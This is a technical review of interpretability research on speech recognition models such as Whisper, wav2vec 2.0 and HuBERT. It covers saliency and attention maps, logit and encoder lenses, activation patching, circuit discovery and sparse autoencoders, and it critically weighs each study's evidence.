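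$$S(t,f) = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,(1-M_i(t,f))}{\sum_i (1-M_i(t,f))}$$

The mask $M_i$ is 0 at hidden points and 1 elsewhere. About 10,000 runs hide any given point, each with a different selection of other patches, so the effects of the others largely average out. Random masking also gives credit to both patches when two carry the same cue. Hiding only one of them changes nothing, but about a quarter of the runs hide both.

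A second set of 2,000 runs hid earlier words of the transcript instead of sound. Most full words had compact saliency maps, but the maps for punctuation and "years" were scattered. "Years" often follows a number that the model has already written, so the model may be able to predict it from the text alone.

Fucci and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the highest-scoring points from the spectrogram, 5% at a time, and tracking the word error rate. Errors should rise quickly if a map has identified the points the recogniser relies on. SPES scored 92.5, where the maximum is roughly 100. Masking single points instead of patches scored 71.4, and an older method that covers all but random bubbles of the spectrogram in noise scored 65.0. The test somewhat favours SPES over the noise method because SPES and the test set points to the same neutral value.

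### Why sound is harder to mask than text

A researcher can delete a word from a text and see how the output changes, but a recording has no ready-made unit to delete, and its neighbouring frames largely duplicate one another.

Computing time is another obstacle, since every output token needs its own map. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used SPES on about three hours of English speech. Their smallest recogniser transcribed it in about 2.5 minutes, but the explanations took about 27 hours, roughly 650 times as long. For their largest model, the explanations took six to eight days.

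A masked region is also a sound, and often an unusual one. SPES replaces hidden points with the recording's average energy. The recognisers had seen this in training, because their developers masked spectrograms the same way to make the recognisers robust. A model without such training might react to the mask itself.

An experiment on phonemic restoration shows how much the filling matters. When noise replaces a speech sound, people tend to hear the sound as if it were still there, but a silent gap breaks the illusion. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, tested whether wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3 behave similarly. They used 30 words and 30 invented words with an [m], [n], [r] or [l] at the start of the last syllable, such as the [m] in "taxonomy". Besides the clean recordings, they prepared four altered versions:

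- noise on top of the sound
- noise in place of the sound
- silence in place of the sound and its traces in neighbouring sounds
- a shorter silence that kept those traces

Probes on the encoders then tried to identify how and where the mouth forms the consonant, and whether it is voiced.

The models showed the opposite pattern to people. Probes did worst when noise replaced the sound and better when silence did. They did better still with the shorter silence, and generally best when noise was added on top of the sound. In each model's best layer, when noise filled the gap, most misidentified sounds were labeled as fricatives such as [s] and [f], which are themselves noisy (74% for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% for Whisper). When silence filled it, the most common mistakes were plosives such as [t] and [p], which begin with a brief closure (31% and 41%). So a mask can put a false [s] or [t] where the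 original sound was, and a saliency method would attribute the resulting error to the loss of the original.

The probes identified the consonants better from wav2vec 2.0 than from Whisper in most conditions. With wav2vec 2.0, they also did better on real words than on invented ones, as people do, but with Whisper there was no difference. However, the experiment tested only the encoders, and Whisper may use what it has learned about words mainly in its decoder. The probes were also trained on clean speech from TIMIT, so some of their errors may come from unfamiliar vectors rather than from information the encoder lost.

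### Tests against known answers

For most transcripts, nobody knows which moments of audio a correct explanation should pick out. The TIMIT speech dataset gives an approximate answer because linguists marked its phoneme boundaries by hand. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used these boundaries to test LIME, a popular perturbation method. LIME silences random segments of a recording and checks whether a given phoneme still appears in the output. It then fits a linear model to predict this from the segments that remain, and ranks the segments by their weights.

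Wu and colleagues explained a phoneme recogniser's output for one sentence read by 630 speakers. They compared basic LIME with two variants. The first silences only segments within a sliding window. The second does the same but uses equal 70-millisecond slices instead of the linguists' segments. The table gives the share of phonemes whose true segment ranked near the top.

| Method | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
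|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME with a sliding window | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Sliding window and 70-millisecond slices | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random order | 0–3% | 6–12% | 13–16% |

The jump in the third row is partly an artefact. Nearly 40% of the true segments overlap more than one time slice, and a hit on any of those slices counts, so a slightly misplaced explanation can still pass. The marks are also an imperfect reference, because the sounds on either side of a phoneme carry traces of it and a recogniser may depend on them.

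In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) used TIMIT to check frequencies as well as times. They trained a recogniser, applied SPES to 2,191 sentences it had transcribed without error, and kept the top 3% of points in each saliency map. Those points included the first formant in 71% of men's vowels and 65% of women's, and the second formant in 74% and 72%. These two formants largely determine which vowel people hear. The third and fourth formants were included in only about 47% and 29% of vowels. For "sh", the salient points included the loudest frequency about three quarters of the time. For "f", which has no clear peak, they included it in 20% of cases for men and 8% for women.

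This agreement with phonetics makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of work on text models, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish plausible explanations, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. For SPES, the deletion test is the better evidence of faithfulness.

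Repeating a measurement should also give the same explanation. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 nine times on the same data with different random seeds. The models identified speakers, genders and spoken commands with about 99% accuracy or better. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the 20% of input positions with the highest attribution scores. Two random rankings would share about 20% of these positions. The best method, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from silence to the real recording, produced less than 50% overlap on most tasks. The overlap for LIME with fine time slices was often barely above chance.

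Averaging the scores over whole words afterwards did not help. Hiding whole words from the start helped only for spoken commands, where one or two words usually determine the answer. Shen and colleagues conclude that standard attribution methods are generally unreliable for speech. But their test assumes that equally accurate models rely on the same moments in a recording, which may be false for tasks about the speaker's voice. Every stretch of speech carries cues to the speaker, so two models could rely on different stretches, and their attribution maps would then differ even if both were correct.

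### Why one word and not another

An ordinary saliency map shows what a word depends on in general, but researchers often want to know why the model chose that word over a particular alternative. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied speech translation from English to Italian, where "I am curious" becomes "curioso" for a man and "curiosa" for a woman. The English words do not reveal the speaker's gender, but the voice may influence the choice.

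Text researchers usually score a mask by how much it lowers the probability of the chosen word, $p(t)$, minus how much it lowers that of the alternative, $p(f)$. Conti and colleagues instead calculate the chosen word's share of the two probabilities, $q$, and subtract its value after masking, $q'$, from its value before:

$$S = q - q', \qquad q = \frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(f)}$$

Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 0.90 and "curioso" 0.01. One mask muffles the whole word and halves both probabilities. Another removes a cue to gender and changes them to 0.80 and 0.11. The usual score is higher for the first mask (0.445) than for the second (0.20), even though the first mask doesn't change the ratio between the two probabilities. The new score is 0 for the first mask and 0.11 for the second.

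On English-to-French translation, hiding the top 5% of points switched more than 70% of feminine words to the masculine form. For masculine words, the switch rate levelled off at about 30%, perhaps because the model uses the masculine by default. Both rates exclude cases where the model produced neither form from the masked recording. Still, the result shows that changing the sound can change the gender of the output, which a gender probe cannot show.

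### Whisper's word-aligning heads

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation that takes much less computation, since the model calculates them anyway. For each token it generates, Whisper's decoder takes weighted averages of the encoder's vectors. Each cross-attention head has its own weights, which add up to 1 across the frames. In some heads, the largest weights move steadily through the recording as the transcript advances, so they indicate when each word was spoken.

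Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, searched for such heads among the 384 in the medium-sized Whisper. They first used known word boundaries to pick the most accurate head for each TIMIT recording. Just 20 heads accounted for the best choice in 72% of recordings. To find good heads without knowing the boundaries, they gave each head's table of weights $A$, with a row for each token and a column for each frame, the score

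$$s(A) = \sum_{k} \lVert A_{k,\cdot} \rVert_2 + \sum_{t} \lVert A_{\cdot,t} \rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. A row with all its weight on one frame contributes 1, while a row that spreads its weight evenly over 100 frames contributes 0.1. The column terms likewise favour heads in which few tokens share a frame.

Yeh and colleagues averaged the ten highest-scoring heads and read off the times using dynamic time warping, an algorithm that finds the best path forward through the table. They also fed Whisper's transcript back to it, spelled out letter by letter. This gives a word that was one token several rows in the table, which makes its boundaries sharper.

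The table shows F1 scores in percent. A boundary counts as correct if Whisper outputs the right word and places its end within the tolerance. AMI is a collection of recorded meetings.

| Method | TIMIT, 50 ms | TIMIT, 100 ms | AMI, 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head, chosen using the true boundaries | 90.4 | 96.3 | 75.2 |
| Ten filtered heads | 80.7 | 94.7 | 61.9 |
| WhisperX, which adds a separate wav2vec 2.0 aligner | 79.9 | 91.2 | 63.5 |
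| Whisper's built-in selection of heads | 41.2 | 67.1 | 28.5 |

The first two rows use letters. A tolerance of 50 milliseconds is two and a half Whisper frames, so the timings are good for a model whose developers did not train these heads to align words. Dedicated aligners that receive the correct transcript are more precise. The Montreal Forced Aligner, a standard tool, scored 91.0 on TIMIT at 50 milliseconds. On other recordings, *FuseAlign* (2026) reports an average error of about 17 milliseconds, with 7.3% of errors above 50 milliseconds.

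### Attention and causal importance

Attention weights can give accurate timing without faithfully explaining the output. Papi and colleagues compared the weights with SPES maps in three recognisers, two of which also translate. Single heads matched the maps poorly, but averages over heads and layers correlated with them at roughly 0.49 to 0.63. The paper describes this as 49–63% of the input's relevance, but a correlation is not a percentage. The usual measure of shared variation is the squared correlation, which is only 24% to 40% here.

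In the deletion test, attention scored 41.2 and the full SPES maps scored 91.3. Much of that gap arises because attention has no frequency dimension. SPES maps reduced to time alone are a fairer comparison, and they still did better than attention, scoring 52.9.

The mismatch arises partly because the decoder attends to the encoder's output, not the recording. Each encoder vector already contains information from other frames, so a large attention weight on one moment may reflect sound from another. When Papi and colleagues masked encoder vectors instead of the spectrogram, the correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75, which suggests that mixing between frames in the encoder explains only part of the mismatch.

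Research on text models gives more reason to be cautious about attention weights. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments in which very different attention patterns produced the same prediction, and others in which removing heads with large weights barely affected performance. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) found a similar problem in a detector of fake speech. The detector's average attention map hardly changed when the researchers resampled the test recordings. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more weight did more harm, but for synthetic and converted voices, the weights did not indicate which layers mattered.

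Whisper's aligning heads could likewise track words accurately without being necessary for transcription. Testing this requires switching the heads off or patching their activations, then transcribing the recording again.

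## Which model components produce a transcription

Saliency and attention maps don't establish which parts of the network a transcript depends on. To investigate this, researchers either read a middle layer's output as if it were the last layer's, or change a component and transcribe the recording again. Glazer and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) adapted both methods from work on text models and applied them to Qwen2-Audio and Whisper large-v3, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers.

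### Reading the decoder's middle layers

For any layer of the decoder, the logit lens computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z}_t^{l} = E\,\mathbf{r}_t^{l}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t^{l}$ is the activation at layer $l$ for the $t$-th token, after a normalisation step that rescales it, and $E$ is the model's output matrix, with one row per token. Glazer and colleagues define the saturation layer as the first layer whose top-scoring token is the one the model finally writes:

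$$l_t^{*} = \min\{\,l : \arg\max \mathbf{z}_t^{l} = \arg\max \mathbf{z}_t^{L}\,\}$$

$L$ is the last layer. The paper's text also requires the top token to stay the same from then on, but the formula omits this condition, so it would also count a layer where the right token briefly ranked first by chance.

The lens was run on 600 recordings, 100 in each of six languages. In both models, the average probability of the chosen token stayed low until about layer 20, then rose steeply to about 0.8 in the last layers. Around layer 25, the other leading candidates began to sound more like the chosen token, so the last layers seem to select mainly between similar-sounding options.

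Layer 10 may encode the word even if the lens gives it a low probability there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that the lens depends on a middle activation already having the format the output matrix is built to read. At Whisper's first decoder layer, for example, the lens gives the top token a probability of 1, which falls to almost zero over the next layers. Whisper has hardly determined a word after one layer, so the initial probability is probably the result of a format mismatch.

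### Passing a middle encoder layer to the decoder

The encoder has no output matrix, so Glazer and colleagues used the whole decoder as the lens. They stopped the encoder at layer $l$, applied its final normalisation and let the decoder write a transcript from the result:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(l)} = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{h}^{l})\big)$$

They call this the encoder lens. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, had already used the same procedure on smaller versions of Whisper.

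Glazer and colleagues applied it to 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Up to about layer 20, Whisper mostly produced nothing or only punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes produced a fluent sentence that started like the recording but continued differently. One speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe an upsetting day, but decoding from layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27 to layer 30, the output got stuck repeating a phrase in about 60% of the recordings. Only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts.

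These outputs don't reliably show how the encoder's representation of the sentence develops from layer to layer, because the decoder was trained to read only the encoder's last layer. An earlier layer may hold the same information in a different form, a problem that Langedijk and colleagues call representational drift. They also tested a small model trained on logic puzzles and found that its decoder wrote properly formatted answers even when they fed it random noise. Fluent text can therefore come from the decoder alone, so in the bathroom example only "Yes, I need" is evidence of what layer 26 contains.

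The stages also vary between versions of Whisper. In an example from the 24-layer medium version, Langedijk and colleagues got no text from the first seven layers and unrelated text from the next seven. The transcript was nearly right from layer 15 onward, with "not news" in place of "not in use".

For 390 of the 400 files, at least one of Qwen2-Audio's early layers produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door", whatever the language of the recording. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised it from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. Because the sentence appears for almost every file, it does not provide information about any particular recording and is more likely the text model's default when it cannot interpret the audio vectors. Feeding the text model random vectors would test this.

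The exact count is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by language adds up to 447 recordings, not 400. It lists this sentence for 263 Chinese recordings and another stock phrase for 95 Spanish and 89 English ones. Some figures may count repeated occurrences instead of recordings.

Middle layers can still contain usable information. In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) used Whisper large-v2 to transcribe seven languages that have little training data. They used separate recordings to choose the best layer from 24 to 32 for each language. Leaving the encoder early lowered the character error rate for five of the seven. For Javanese, it fell from 41.3% to 36.1% at layer 29. The Javanese transcripts from the last layer were full of Indonesian words, while those from layer 29 stayed closer to the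 sounds. For Kyrgyz, the rate fell from 138.2% to 100.5%, which is still too high for the transcripts to be usable.

Shim and colleagues also matched spoken sentences to their translations by comparing encoder vectors. They removed sentences with names, loanwords and other terms that sound alike in both languages. Matching remained well above chance in the final layers, so those layers contain some meaning as well as sound. This is better evidence than the probes for word categories, which did not control for how the words sound.

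### Replacing and removing activations

Neither lens shows what the model uses when it runs normally. For that, Glazer and colleagues changed the output of one component $C$ at a time, such as an attention block, a feed-forward block (which processes each position separately) or a single attention head. In activation patching, they moved the component's activation $\mathbf{a}_C$ towards $\mathbf{u}_C$, the activation that the same component produced for a reference recording:

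$$\mathbf{a}_C' = \mathbf{a}_C + \alpha\,(\mathbf{u}_C - \mathbf{a}_C), \qquad \alpha \geq 0$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the reference replaces the original completely, and with $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes. In ablation, $\mathbf{a}_C' = \mathbf{0}$.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, prefer zeros to patched activations because a patched activation often keeps traces of the original input. Other researchers object that zeros can push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Both concerns apply to speech, because a replacement from another recording brings in that recording's content, and an encoder may never produce anything like a block of zeros.

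### "White lice" or "white rice"

Glazer and colleagues used patching to study how recognisers weigh sound against context. They synthesised 700 sentences, each with an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one. For example, one says "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 sentences and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then patched in activations from white noise and checked whether the model now wrote the spoken word.

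| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caused by context | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by patching | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Correctable in the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Correctable in the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Surprisingly, adding noise often made the model rely less on context, even though noise should weaken the evidence for "lice". Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder itself contains information about which words are likely, and that this information can override the sound.

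Much depends on what counts as a correction, and the paper gives no rule. Whisper's encoder has two blocks per layer, and its decoder has three. That allows 64 encoder patches and 96 decoder patches for each sentence, before counting single heads or different values of $\alpha$. If a sentence counts as corrected when any one of these works, a high total is easy to reach. Suppose each encoder patch had only a 3% chance of producing "lice", independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 64 would succeed is

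$$1 - 0.97^{64} \approx 0.86$$

which is about the reported rate for the encoder. Real patches are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that 85% could come from many weak and unrelated disturbances. Where "lice" is already a close second, almost any disturbance might tip the balance.

The totals don't show where the bias arises either. If 136 is the number of Whisper sentences that at least one patch corrected, then 120 could be corrected by patching either the encoder or the decoder, ten only by patching the encoder and six only by patching the decoder. Also, because the decoder uses the encoder's output, an encoder patch could correct an error that arises in the decoder, for example by making the "l" stand out more.

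Glazer and colleagues also do not report what the patches do to correct transcripts. Whisper avoided the context error in the other 547 sentences, and running the same patches on those would show how often they change a correct "lice" to "rice". If that happened about as often as the corrections, the patches would only be adding randomness. A remedy would also have to preserve the transcription of ordinary speech. The fairest test would be to choose one patch using half of the sentences, then count how many transcripts it corrects and how many it damages in the other half.

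A graded measure would also be more informative than a count of successes. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) describes one for changes to the audio. It compares the probability of the correct token $b_t$ before and after an edit to the sound of a word, with the same preceding text both times:

$$r_t = \log p(b_t \mid \text{original audio}) - \log p(b_t \mid \text{edited audio})$$

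A positive value means that the edit made the correct token less likely, and a value near zero means that the edit had little effect. The same calculation would show how far each patch moves the model towards "lice", even if the patch doesn't change the transcript.

Glazer and colleagues traced many repetition loops to a single attention head in the decoder, using clean speech instead of noise as the reference.

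### Attention heads chosen in advance

In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) studied a different kind of recogniser and avoided most of these problems. To find out how a text model that has never received audio can transcribe it, they connected Whisper's encoder to three text models. They left the encoder and the text models unchanged and trained only a small projector between them, on 100 hours of speech.

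One hypothesis was that transcription relies on induction heads, which text models use to continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes it more likely as the next token. Transcription is similar because the audio vectors hold a rough version of the sentence, and after writing one word, the model must find the next one in the audio.

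Fedorchenko and Alumäe identified these heads without using any speech. They gave each text model $N = 50$ random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and scored each head by its attention to the token that came next the first time:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} a_{N+i,\;i+1}$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $j$. They then prevented the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to the audio. For comparison, they did the same with ten sets of ten random heads from the same layers. The ranges in the table cover three training runs.

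| Text model | Word error rate, unchanged | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

The same ten heads, chosen in advance, were used for every recording, so the result does not come from trying many patches and picking the best. The comparison with random heads also rules out general damage to those layers as the explanation. Induction heads clearly contribute to transcription in these systems, but Llama and Ministral still got more than 90% of words right without the ten heads, so other components can produce most of the transcription. Whisper's own decoder, trained on speech from the start, may work differently.

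The same paper shows that removing a single component can be misleading. In layer 8 of Llama, two heads read the same values from the audio but write them in nearly opposite directions, so they partly cancel each other. This removes the attention both heads give to irrelevant moments, so together they focus more sharply on the word just written than the main head does alone. Blocking only the main head raised the word error rate to between 45% and 56%, while blocking both left it between 3.8% and 7.2%. Most of the damage from blocking the main head therefore came from the other head's uncancelled output, and testing the main head alone would have made it seem essential.

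### Finding circuits with learned masks

Circuit discovery tests many components together to find a small part of the network, called a circuit, that can perform a task when the rest is switched off. Yu and colleagues developed DiscoGP for text models. It learns an on/off switch for every weight and every connection between components. In a transformer, each component's output feeds into all later layers, so the number of connections grows quickly with depth. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*.

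Each switch $i$ has an adjustable number $l_i$. During training, the method adds random noise $g_i$ to it and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i + g_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how close the scores get to either end. The network runs with the hard switch $m_i$. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $l_i$ through the smooth score $s_i$, because the hard switch has no useful gradient.

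Three terms determine which switches stay on. The fidelity term rewards the circuit for giving the target answer $\hat{y}_i$ to each input $x_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} = -\sum_i \log p_m(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

The completeness term concerns the complement $\tilde m = 1 - m$, which is the network that remains after removing the circuit. The term is smallest when the complement gives all $K$ labels the same probability:

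$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{\tilde m}(y_k \mid x_i)$$

The sparsity term is the average of $\sigma(l_i)$ over the connections plus its average over the weights, which penalises every switch that stays on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in \text{connections}} \sigma(l_i) + \operatorname*{mean}_{j \in \text{weights}} \sigma(l_j)$$

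Training minimises a weighted sum, in which $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_s$ set the importance of completeness and sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The encoders do not classify by themselves, so Wei and colleagues added a small classifier on top. For phonemes, they used recordings of 20 English speakers saying short syllables. On the 15 vowels, a circuit with 3.1% of wav2vec 2.0's weights and 0.6% of its connections scored 85.6% on test recordings, while the full frozen model with a trained classifier scored 55.3%.

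### The random-network control

Wei and colleagues also searched for circuits in untrained networks with random weights. The table gives accuracy on test recordings.

| Task | wav2vec 2.0, full | wav2vec 2.0, circuit | wav2vec 2.0, random circuit | HuBERT, full | HuBERT, circuit | HuBERT, random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vowels | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| 24 consonants | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
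| Spoken keywords | 89.8% | 94.1% | 78.1% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Four emotions | 59.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 63.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| Fake speech | 92% | 88.7% | 89% | 95% | 96% | 89% |

They conclude that the circuits reflect computation learned in pretraining, because the random networks usually do worse. The gap is 11 to 24 points for vowels, consonants and keywords, which is good evidence that pretraining leaves structure the search can use.

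But the random networks do too well for the circuits to reflect only what the model learned in pretraining. On vowels, a masked random network beats the full pretrained wav2vec 2.0 by 19 points. Choosing which weights to keep is evidently a powerful form of training. The search can switch about 85 million weights on or off in HuBERT's base version, whereas a linear probe for 15 vowels on the same model has 11,535 adjustable values.

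Image researchers had already seen this effect. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reported that a mask alone raised an untrained network's accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10% to nearly 40%. Later that year, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* described masked random networks that matched a dense network's performance.

In another control, Wei and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a fixed random one, and the wav2vec 2.0 vowel circuit still scored 85.3%. A full encoder with a random classifier should score close to chance, about 7% for 15 equally common vowels. The mask therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, by adapting the encoder to an arbitrary classifier. Wei and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the relevant computation is in the encoder and not in the classifier.

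The vowel circuit cannot be a faithful reduced copy of the full model either. It is correct on 85.6% of the test recordings and the full model on 55.3%, so the two must disagree on at least 30% of them. The fidelity term can use either the original model's answers or the correct labels as targets, and a gain this large suggests the search used the labels. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that masks can adapt a model much as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning the top two layers of wav2vec 2.0 gave 77.8% accuracy, lower than the circuit's.

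At detecting fake speech, the random network did as well as the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 (89% and 88.7%) but worse than HuBERT (96%). The tie is probably due more to the measure than to the networks. Roughly nine in ten recordings in the test collection, ASVspoof 2019, are fake, so a detector that always answered "fake" would score about 90%, and neither wav2vec 2.0 circuit clearly beats that. A measure that gives real and fake recordings equal weight would show whether the circuits had learned anything.

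These controls support treating the circuits as a kind of probe. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks as probes on the text model BERT and judged them partly by how badly they did on random networks. Their score for identifying grammatical links between words fell from 86.9 on the pretrained model to 39.8 on a completely random one. Wei and colleagues argue that circuits are more causal than probes because the search selects the operations that produce the answer. Those operations produce the answer in the masked network, but the full model may use others. Neither wav2vec 2.0 nor HuBERT was originally trained to name vowels. To show that they use the vowel circuit, researchers would have to remove it and measure the effect on the original training task, or on a speech recogniser built from the full encoder.

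### More than one circuit for the same task

A circuit that matches the full model may not be the only one that does. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly used DiscoGP to find circuits in GPT-2, a text model, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, scored 100% but shared only 96 connections.

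This also weakens the completeness test, which treats a poor score from the rest of the model as evidence that the removed circuit contained everything the task needs. With the first circuit removed, the rest of GPT-2 scored 46.2%, even though it still had about 93% of the connections in a second circuit that scores 100% by itself. A poor score therefore doesn't rule out a second working circuit in the rest of the model. For speech, Wei and colleagues include the completeness term in training but do not report how well the remaining networks perform.

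The follow-up paper *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) merges 39 circuits cut from HuBERT, each of which detects one vowel or consonant, into a system that transcribes two-sound syllables. The merged system got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran separately. The circuits can therefore share most of their parts with little loss of accuracy, but the paper doesn't compare the system with one built from a random network. In the earlier experiments, masked random versions of HuBERT recognised 77.3% of vowels and 57.4% of consonants. If vowel and consonant errors were independent, a transcriber with no pretraining might get about 44% of syllables right.

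## Sparse features and steering in speech encoders

Circuit searches select from a network's existing parts, which can be hard to interpret. In the November 2024 blog post *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov examined single neurons in the smallest version of Whisper. One neuron reached both its highest and lowest values on "m" sounds, so its value did not simply measure how "m"-like a sound was. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that each respond to one kind of sound.

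### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The usual explanation for mixed responses, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network's features have overlapping directions. For example, two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the vector scores 1 along that feature's direction and −0.5 along the other two, so discarding negative scores recovers the feature. When two features are active with strength 1, each scores only 0.5, and when all three are equally active, they cancel out. This works only if few features are active at once, which is why the autoencoder is trained to find sparse descriptions.

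It converts an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most feature strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2$.

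In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. Both models use 768-dimensional vectors, and each autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times as many. For a recording of $n$ frames, $\sigma$ keeps the $50n$ largest strengths, so an average of 50 features are active per frame. The training audio totaled about 2,800 hours, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. When the team replaced Whisper's last-layer activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech rose only from 5.1% to 5.2%, so the reconstructions lose little of what Whisper needs for transcription.

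The method did not suit EnCodec, a neural codec. The autoencoder used only about as many features as the codec's vectors have dimensions, and Aparin and colleagues dropped EnCodec from the study. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also studies codecs, using autoencoders for single frames to explore steering of age, gender and accent.

Earlier work on Whisper was informal and demonstrated each of the following effects only once. Sadov built on experiments by Ellena Reid, who had trained a sparse autoencoder on the smallest Whisper model. Turning down one feature that responded to "th" removed that sound from several places in a transcript. In Whisper large-v3, another feature fired in gaps between words where a writer would put a comma, and multiplying it by 100 filled the transcript with commas.

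### Naming a feature that has no text

Researchers can name a feature in a text model by reading the words that activate it most. But a speech feature may respond to 20 milliseconds of sound, which is too short for a person to recognise in isolation. Aparin and colleagues therefore combined several methods. The simplest was to listen to the clips that activated a feature most strongly, drawn from a reference set of 1,000 recordings.

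They also averaged the mel spectrograms of one-second windows centred on the frames where a feature fired. If a feature marks the start of speech, the energy in its average should lie to the right of centre, and if it marks the end, to the left. They used this to find two features in HuBERT's layer 11, one that fires where speech begins and one that fires where it ends.

For phonemes, they used software that aligns a transcript with its recording. A feature received a phoneme's label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature fired. Labels from the last layers matched the true phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This scoring is lenient because a frame counted as correct if any active feature had the right label. With dozens of features active and about 40 phonemes, some matches would occur by chance, and the paper gives no baseline from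 shuffled labels.

A search for features that match existing labels found some for whispered speech, laughter, sighs and sneezes, but none that reliably picked out breathing or animal sounds. The best feature for whispered speech reached an F1 score of 0.6.

Automatic captioning should scale better than labelling features by ear, but it can mislabel speech sounds. Aparin and colleagues joined the frames that activated a feature, cut the result into two-second pieces, and had a captioning model describe each piece. A text model then condensed the captions into one label. This worked for ringing alarms, birdsong and guitars, but a feature for the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds, so it had little training in describing phonetic detail. Joining the frames makes the problem worse, because isolated vowels from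 different people can sound like several people in conversation.

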